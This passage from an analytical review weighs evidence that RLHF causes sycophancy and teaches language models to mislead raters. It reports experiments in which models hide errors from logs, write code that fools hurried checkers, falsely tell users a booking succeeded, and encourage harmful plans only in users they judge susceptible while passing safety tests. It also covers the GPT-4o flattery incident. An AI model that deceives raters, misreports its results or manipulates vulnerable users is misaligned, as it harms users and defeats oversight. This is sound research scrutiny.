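Under weak pressure, the condition simplifies to a comparison of average rewards, and the second theorem shows that sycophancy rises if agreeing replies have the higher average. Under strong pressure, averages can mislead because rare, very high rewards dominate. For example, imagine that 30 percent of replies agree at first and that every agreeing reply receives a reward of 1, while correcting replies receive 0 except for one in a hundred, which receives 3. Agreement then rises to about 49 percent at $\beta = 1$ but is below 10 percent at $\beta = 3$. A developer who tests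 a lightly optimized policy could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a heavily optimized one.

### From comparisons to reward

The reward comes from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees and the other corrects, can create a gap in average reward between the two groups. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing reply. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the gap. The gap of 0.5 in the worked case would arise if raters chose the agreeing reply in 62 percent of mixed pairs.

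Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs even when agreement has a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement still wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the absurd replies lose so heavily that the average reward for agreement falls slightly below that for correction. If raters' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, their bias toward agreement guarantees a higher average reward for agreement only when it exceeds a threshold that depends on the model's average error.

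Raters may favor agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Given the second possibility, the researchers conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they didn't test this.

The researchers tested whether the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies predicts behavior. For prompts with a wrong hint or an "Are you sure?" challenge, they generated 64 replies of each kind and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the finetuned model it came from.

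The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two kinds of reply, which weakens this test. The agreeing replies may have had a warmer style, and the reward models may have been scoring that style rather than the agreement. For most prompts the reward favored correction, so a developer who trained on a mixture of prompts could see sycophancy fall on average while it rose on a third of them.

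The correction they propose subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt, the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked case this comes to 0.5, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30 percent. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy from ordinary RLHF. The researchers prove this but don't test the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The developer also needs a way to detect agreement, and a policy optimized against a detector may learn to exploit its errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would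 not remove the sycophancy that the model already had.

### How strongly the human data favor agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that raters' preference for agreement is as general as this account might suggest. They graded replies from three sets of human comparisons:

- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request.
- Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote on replies, usually from two different models.
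- Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap varied widely, from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The gap seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what the developer asks of them.

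This contradicts the earlier work less than it first appears to. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable reply 59 percent of the time, a modest lean like the one Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset by a different method. The new finding is that much of this lean is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves point out that a reward model may still learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it where it doesn't hold.

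A weak preference can still have a large effect. If the 59 percent figure held for replies to false claims, the reward gap would be about 0.35, and agreement would rise from 30 to about 64 percent at $\beta = 4$. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for HH-RLHF as a whole, because the gap on invalid moral claims was smaller. The study didn't train any models on the human comparisons, so it can't show how large the effect would be.

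The study trained models against AI judges. The researchers chose 20 values likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, an AI model wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under each set of instructions. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the value emphasized and 36.9 percent with its opposite, and the difference had grown throughout training. For all 20 values, the model trained with the value emphasized was more sycophantic.

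The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Still, it shows that replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove sycophancy if the judge's instructions equate kindness with agreement.

Sycophancy also depends on the text that precedes a question. Across 14 released models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Without any profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across the models.

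### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main cause, a model should become much more sycophantic when it goes through that stage. Yang and colleagues checked this in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They used SycEval, the opinion test of Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy that scores things like excessive validation. The figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

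| Test | Model | Pretrained | After finetuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
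| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, the pretrained models already had more than half of their final score, and nearly all of the later increase occurred by the end of finetuning on example replies. The pretrained models were the most likely to abandon right answers, but they also produced more malformed text, which makes their scores less reliable.

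The largest rise in sycophancy after finetuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. That stage doesn't use human preferences as a reward, so a rise in sycophancy late in training needn't come from raters.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Finetuning and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three models. In the third, OLMo 3, preference data scored higher. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many finetuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were finetuning datasets. The chosen replies in the preference pairs scored higher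 on average than the rejected ones in all three models, so the preference data favored sycophancy to some degree.

The paper reports that after finetuning, models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. This figure sometimes understates the effect of preference training, because it includes sycophancy that was present before either stage. Tülu 3 scored 72.1 percent on opinions before either stage and 92.0 percent after both, and over a third of that increase came from preference training.

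The study is limited as evidence about RLHF in two other ways. The developers used DPO or a related method for preference training, so none of these models was optimized against a reward model fitted to human choices. Much of the finetuning data also came from larger AI models that had already had preference training. A small model that imitates their replies could pick up sycophancy that RLHF had produced in the larger models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

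### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In the first, it blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In the second, it said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI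 had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update.

OpenAI's account fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, who expect the most sycophancy when users rate replies to their own messages, as they do when they click thumbs-up. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't publish a measurement of each, so the incident can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also said the older reward signal had been restraining flattery, which is evidence against the idea that all human feedback encourages it.

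### How far RLHF is the cause

Sycophancy probably doesn't begin with RLHF. Pretrained and finetuned models already show it, and RLHF could not amplify it without some sycophantic replies to start from. Whether RLHF then increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the comparisons used in training. Optimization can turn raters' modest preference for agreement with false claims into a frequent behavior, but it reduces sycophancy when raters favor correction. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a variant of DPO to train models on preferences that took account of the other people in a conflict, and the share of blameworthy posters whom the models cleared fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent.

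So it is reasonable to call RLHF a cause of sycophancy in a particular model if the model becomes more sycophantic during RLHF, but not the cause of sycophancy in general. The main uncertainty is how much of the sycophancy in finetuning data comes from models that were themselves trained with RLHF. It would help to finetune two copies of the same model, one on replies written by people and the other on replies written by RLHF-trained models, and compare how sycophantic they become.

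A survey written before 2026 could not have used most of this evidence. It could have reported the conclusion of Sharma and colleagues that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments," keeping both "likely" and "in part." The statement "RLHF makes models sycophantic" leaves out those qualifications and the finding that some forms of sycophancy decreased under optimization.

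## Evidence that models learn to mislead human raters

Besides rewarding flattery, which they can notice, raters also approve outputs because they can't see what is wrong with them. An early example comes from the simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017.

### The robot hand

One robot was supposed to grasp an object, and raters compared short video clips of its attempts. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

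This worked because raters saw a single camera view, which doesn't show depth, so a hand hovering in front of an object could look the same as a hand holding it. Raters who couldn't tell the two apart rated them equally, and the reward model learned to do the same. Hovering is presumably also easier to learn than grasping, and a policy that already gets full reward for hovering gains nothing by learning to grasp.

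The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth, which dealt with this particular problem. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what the raters were missing. OpenAI didn't report how often the trick fooled raters, so the case shows that such behavior can arise, but not how common it is.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a mathematical account of this situation. In their model, the rater sees only an observation $o$ of what happened, $s$, and has to guess the rest. Let $B(s' \mid o)$ be the probability that the rater assigns to a possibility $s'$ after seeing $o$, and let $G(s')$ be its true value. The rater then values what happened at

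$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

and chooses between outputs by the Bradley-Terry rule, using this value instead of the true one. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, so it favors the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only the log. A failed installation leaves an error message in the log, unless the assistant has added a command that hides errors. If the log doesn't mention a package, the assistant may have hidden a failure, or it may never have tried to install the package. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and no attempt 0. A rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it hides a failure, and so values it at −1. The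 averages are then:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and lets errors show | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide errors, although letting them show is better. It stops favoring hiding only when the rater thinks a log that shows no errors has more than an 80 percent chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater's choices in their version of this example, and the policies switched behavior at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

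Too much suspicion from raters causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves the log empty by default. If the rater doubts that an empty log means success, RLHF can teach the assistant to print a long report that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues describe two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the rater overestimate its work more than a reference policy would, and looks better as a result. In overjustification, the policy corrects the rater's underestimates but loses real value in doing so. Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that is best by the rater's estimate but not in truth must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a policy that is best in truth but not by the rater's estimate.

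The policy that RLHF favors looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the best policy's gap. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the favored policy must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

The result also applies to DPO, because the rater sees no more when there is no reward model. It doesn't predict how often deceptive inflation occurs in practice, and Lang and colleagues demonstrated it only in deliberately simple settings. They also tried giving the learning algorithm information about the rater's beliefs. The algorithm found the best policy in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In some situations even this information isn't enough, because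 raters with very different goals would give exactly the same feedback.

### An experiment with raters short of time

Raters can also miss errors that are in plain view, if they don't have time to look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. They used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently:

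- Reading questions from a dataset called QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.
- Programming problems from a benchmark called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for the problem, of which there were 34 on average.

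The researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B for the reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, then trained both with reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they used a rule to approximate raters' verdicts. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

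The evaluation used 10 students who knew Python and 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, never judged the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts. They gave their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval.

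The correctness of the outputs barely changed with RLHF, but raters approved more of them:

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

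The last column measures misleading most directly. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so changes in accuracy don't affect it. The increases they report as 24 percent for reading and 18 percent for programming are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60 percent more wrong outputs in both cases. With the task-specific reward, raters' verdicts on reading questions became less accurate than chance.

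Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The raters' comments suggest how the outputs persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before RLHF the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF its arguments were more consistent, and made-up statistics in one of them persuaded a rater. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the program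 from before RLHF passed 58.1 percent of the benchmark's tests, and the rater found the mistake by reading the code. The program from after RLHF passed only 32.6 percent, but it passed all three tests the rater wrote.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for true correctness, and had raters judge 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise in the original experiment.

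### A challenge to the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disputed this. They found several problems:

- The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. They scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they had no means of checking it.
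- The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original experiment, where accuracy fell from about 52 to about 50 percent, which is chance with two answer choices. But the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 percent of questions. They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72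 percent along with the reward.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. Their first author pointed to earlier research in which human judges couldn't see the full text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other information to rely on, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention these design choices.

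The reply is reasonable when applied to the reward model, since hurried raters do judge arguments without checking them against the source. It is weaker when applied to the policy, because a policy that can't see the relevant part of the passage can't learn to answer correctly and can only improve its argument. Few developers would deliberately train a model that way.

The critics' evidence has gaps too. They attribute the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered as well, and they didn't test the two separately. They also reran only one of the three setups, and without human raters. A model that answers 72 percent of questions correctly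 might still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers, and testing that requires human judgments.

The figures for the raters' mistakes therefore remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But it is now doubtful that ordinary RLHF would produce effects that large, and Chandna and colleagues think the effects are probably much inflated. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

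### Training on the approval of users

Carroll had earlier studied that incentive in a setting where the feedback comes from the chatbot's users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI added before the GPT-4o incident. They simulated the users with other language models. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from ratings of single replies and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

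One study trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation where the researchers expected problems. In one, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the other two, it learned to play down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Similar behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

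In these runs every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement of harmful plans. Users described themselves in ways that hinted at which kind they were, such as by seeming gullible or independent in their decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

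An average over all users would hardly reveal such a policy. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

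No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose feedback that would reward bad behavior in some conversations, so it is unsurprising that the chatbot learned to earn those rewards. It is more informative that the chatbot targeted susceptible users and that the tests failed to detect this. Williams and colleagues point out that the targeting doesn't carry over easily to RLHF with paid raters, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its output. It can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues also mention an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who used carefully designed training sequences to test whether a model's sycophancy could develop into tampering with its reward, and found this only in very rare cases.

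### Fooling, selection and intent

The sentence "RLHF teaches models to deceive people" can mean that raters approve more wrong outputs after training, that training rewards outputs for fooling raters, or that the model intends to deceive them.

Only a test with people can show that raters are fooled more often. Wen and colleagues ran such a test with two 7-billion-parameter models and raters who had three or ten minutes. They acknowledge that longer time limits or more expert raters might give different results.

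The evidence that training can select for fooling raters is broader. The robot hand is one example. Lang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this selection occurs whenever deceptive inflation looks best to the rater. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues and the simulations by Williams and colleagues also support it. Training can select for fooling raters as long as undetected errors earn more reward than detected ones. But a policy can also earn reward by being right, and the rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests that it may do so when it has the information it needs. How often fooling raters is easier than being right in a well-built system remains unknown, particularly for the most capable models of 2026, since the language models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

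A model can mislead raters without intending to. A robot that gets a high score for hovering its hand in front of a ball need not have any representation of the rater. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by letting a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, nearly always on the grounds that it was for their own good, and in rare cases it included openly harmful motives. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its output, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They suspect that training distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever earned reward.

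Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. An earlier version had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them when a trigger appeared. The probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model's programs. That model may have had no internal sign of deception, or the probe may have been built to detect the wrong one.

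These studies don't provide good support for the claim that models intend to deceive raters. "Deceive" can still be accurate under Lang and colleagues' definition, which requires only "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. If a survey uses the word without this definition, readers may assume intent.

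## Casper et al., a survey organized around limitations

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 32 researchers led by Stephen Casper and Xander Davies collected the known problems with RLHF, concentrating on language models. The survey came out a year before Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at fooling raters. It reviews more than 250 papers, according to Casper's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Casper and colleagues wrote that research and product teams already knew about many of the problems, but that little public work had set them out in an organized way.

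### Two labels for 23 problems

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems, grouped by the step of RLHF in which they arise, and label 13 of them tractable and 10 fundamental. Developers could address a tractable problem within RLHF by using better methods. To overcome a fundamental one, they would need a method that is "no longer a form of RLHF," so they must either avoid RLHF or compensate for the problem with other safety measures. Appendix B gives a short reason for each label.

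The labels resemble the engineering and limit framings, but they apply to single problems and not to RLHF as a whole. A reader can therefore dispute one label without rejecting the survey. The drawback is that each of the three failures comes up in several places, under different labels. The four reporting questions have these answers:

| Failure | Primary study cited? | Design and size of effect? | Placement | Conclusion drawn |
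|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Yes, Gao and colleagues, four times | Neither | One fundamental problem, two tractable ones | Collect fresh labels and watch for warning signs |
| Sycophancy | Yes, Perez and colleagues | Neither | Two fundamental problems, one tractable one | Select and train raters better |
| Misleading of raters | Only the robot hand, credited to a later work | The hand's setup, but no rate | Two fundamental problems, two tractable ones | Give raters more information, and don't rely on RLHF alone |

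### Overoptimization

Casper and colleagues discuss overoptimization mainly under the fundamental problem that optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking. Their evidence is mostly theoretical. Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that proxy rewards that cannot be hacked are very rare in complex environments, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that under mild conditions developers should expect hacking by default. The survey's practical example is that language models trained without a KL penalty often learn to write nonsense.

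In this entry, Casper and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues as one of three references for the general claim that strong optimization of an imperfect measure tends to harm the real goal. They cite Gao and colleagues three more times for smaller points, namely that the apparent quality of a reward model may depend on choices such as the training algorithm and the amount of computing power, that reward models are least accurate on the unfamiliar outputs toward which the policy moves, and that measuring KL divergence might help developers notice overoptimization. Casper and colleagues don't explain that a gold reward model stood in for people, and they give no curve, model size or peak.

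Casper et al. had room for such details, since they give figures on other subjects. They report that raters agreed with each other or with researchers 63 to 77 percent of the time in three projects, and that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

The omission matters because the experiment would have helped readers interpret the label "fundamental". According to Appendix B, the problem is fundamental because reward hacking "will always be a possibility" if the reward model is imperfect. That is true, but a developer also needs to know how soon the decline begins and what delays it. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models and more comparisons allow a higher peak, so developers can reduce the harm substantially without abandoning RLHF, even if they can never rule it out.

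One of the survey's claims also looks more settled than it was. Casper and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022) to show that reward hacking becomes more likely as agents become more capable. They don't mention a result that seems to conflict with this: Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on overoptimization. The two studies used different tasks, so both may be right.

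The survey discusses detecting overoptimization under a problem it classes as tractable, which is training efficiently without letting the policy overfit the reward model. Developers usually handle this by collecting new labels after a certain amount of training. Doing so too often wastes information in the existing labels, but if developers wait too long, the policy reaches outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Casper and colleagues warn that developers will struggle to detect overoptimization unless they have labels for the kind of output the policy is now producing. They suggest tracking the KL divergence or the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

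It makes sense to label detection tractable and hacking itself fundamental, because a developer can notice a decline and stop training without a perfect reward model. The suggestion about KL divergence is weaker, because in the experiments by Gao and colleagues the peak came at different divergences for different reward models and methods. A KL figure can therefore show that a policy has moved far, but not whether it has passed the peak.

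### Sycophancy

Casper and colleagues mention sycophancy under three problems:

- Some raters have harmful biases and opinions, and models may pander to them (tractable).
- Models can mislead people, and RLHF can contribute to sycophancy (fundamental).
- Optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power, and sycophancy is an example of how a language model might influence people (fundamental).

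All three passages cite Perez and colleagues. The labels don't have to conflict, because a behavior can have several causes, but they call for different remedies. If sycophancy comes from biased raters, the remedy in Appendix B is to select and train raters better. If it comes from human fallibility or from a tendency to seek power, that remedy isn't enough. Casper and colleagues don't estimate how much each cause contributes, so it isn't clear from their survey whether developers can make RLHF free of sycophancy.

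Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since lent the tractable label some support by finding that the preference for agreement varied widely between datasets with different raters and instructions. But the survey's reason for the label is too narrow. A rater with no objectionable opinions may still like a reply that agrees with the user, and removing biased raters would not change that.

The link with power is the least convincing. Casper and colleagues argue that a question-answering model could have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics, and give sycophancy as another example. But a policy can learn to flatter simply because flattering replies earned higher scores. Measurements of how often a model agrees with users, like those of Perez and colleagues, can't distinguish such learned flattery from an attempt to gain influence.

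Casper and colleagues are more careful about calling RLHF a cause of sycophancy. In their passage on biased raters, they write that pretrained models are sycophantic too, and that RLHF has not solved the problem and sometimes amplifies it, but that the extent to which RLHF causes it "remains unclear." This was the right conclusion in mid-2023, because Perez and colleagues had found about as much sycophancy in models without RLHF as in models with a lot of it, and Sharma and colleagues did not publish their study of raters' preferences until October. It has also held up well, since the 2026 experiments suggest that RLHF can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

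A reader of the survey can't tell why the hedge is there, though, because Casper and colleagues leave out the comparison between models with and without RLHF. They also leave it out of the passage on misleading people, which cites the same study for the plain statement that RLHF can contribute to sycophancy. Someone who read only that passage would come away more confident than the authors were.

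Another of their citations is imprecise. They write that sycophancy can worsen with model size and cite both Perez and colleagues and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that predates the modern form of RLHF. Of the two, only Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in large language models.

Sycophancy belongs at least as much under the tractable problem that pretrained models bring their biases into RLHF as it does under power-seeking. Casper and colleagues had already noted that pretrained models show sycophancy, but they don't mention it in their entry on this problem. The entry describes how a policy can inherit flaws from internet text, and in Appendix B they recommend better base models.

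### Misleading raters

The survey's argument that RLHF can mislead raters is stronger than its evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that a reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good for them, so RLHF rewards misleading behavior that wins approval. They call this problem fundamental because people remain fallible, "especially against optimization pressure from the learned policy."

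Casper and colleagues cite an article about Galactica to support the claim that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, but the article's title describes a model trained on scientific knowledge, not on human feedback. They cite a news story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot to support the claim that RLHF can contribute to the "gaslighting" of people. These sources show that language models can produce convincing falsehoods and manipulative replies, but not that RLHF made them do it more often. Casper and colleagues could have said more plainly that this part of their case was mostly argument.

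Casper et al. had better evidence that raters miss errors, and they report it under a neighboring problem, that people judge difficult tasks poorly. Saunders and colleagues (2022) had people evaluate a model's summaries with no time limit, and the evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors. Unlike the survey's passages on overoptimization and sycophancy, the sentence on this experiment gives both a design and an effect size. However, the experiment tested how well people find errors, not whether training makes a model's errors harder to find.

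Casper and colleagues use the robot hand to illustrate a problem they class as tractable, that raters see only part of what happened. They explain how the hand exploited the two-dimensional view, and in Appendix B they suggest showing raters everything the policy can observe. They credit the experiment to Krakovna and colleagues (2020), although OpenAI had originally described the behavior in its 2017 post.

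Appendix A has a more general treatment of what raters can see. Researchers usually model feedback as

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the feedback, $\mathcal{H}$ is one human with fixed desires, $x_i$ is the example to judge, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Casper and colleagues propose replacing this with

$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\; \mathcal{H}_j^{\text{feedback}},\; c_i^{\text{feedback}}\big)$$

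Here $\mathcal{H}_j^{\text{feedback}}$ is one of many possible raters, $c_i^{\text{feedback}}$ is the context in which that rater judges, and $v$ turns the example into what the rater sees. The function $v$ also depends on the policy $\pi_\theta$, because a rater might have tools for inspecting the model.

For the robot hand, $v$ gives nearly the same picture of hovering and grasping. More raters of the same kind would not help, but a different $v$ would, such as the view with white lines drawn in the scene. Casper and colleagues use the formula only to show what the standard model leaves out. The following year, Lang and colleagues worked out which policies RLHF favors when raters see only part of what happened.

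Casper and colleagues acknowledge that partial information and human fallibility are hard to separate in practice, because a rater who lacks time or attention may in effect have only part of the information. They label simple mistakes tractable, since better working conditions and quality checks can reduce them. The results of Wen and colleagues fit this label if their raters failed because they had only three or ten minutes, and the fundamental label if the raters would have failed even with more time. An experiment with much longer time limits could help decide between the two.

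### What "fundamental" means

Casper and colleagues use the word "fundamental" for several kinds of difficulty, as the reasons in Appendix B make clear:

| Fundamental problem | Reason in Appendix B |
|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks poorly | Human intelligence is limited, and some models may be superhuman |
| Models can mislead people | People are fallible, especially under optimization pressure |
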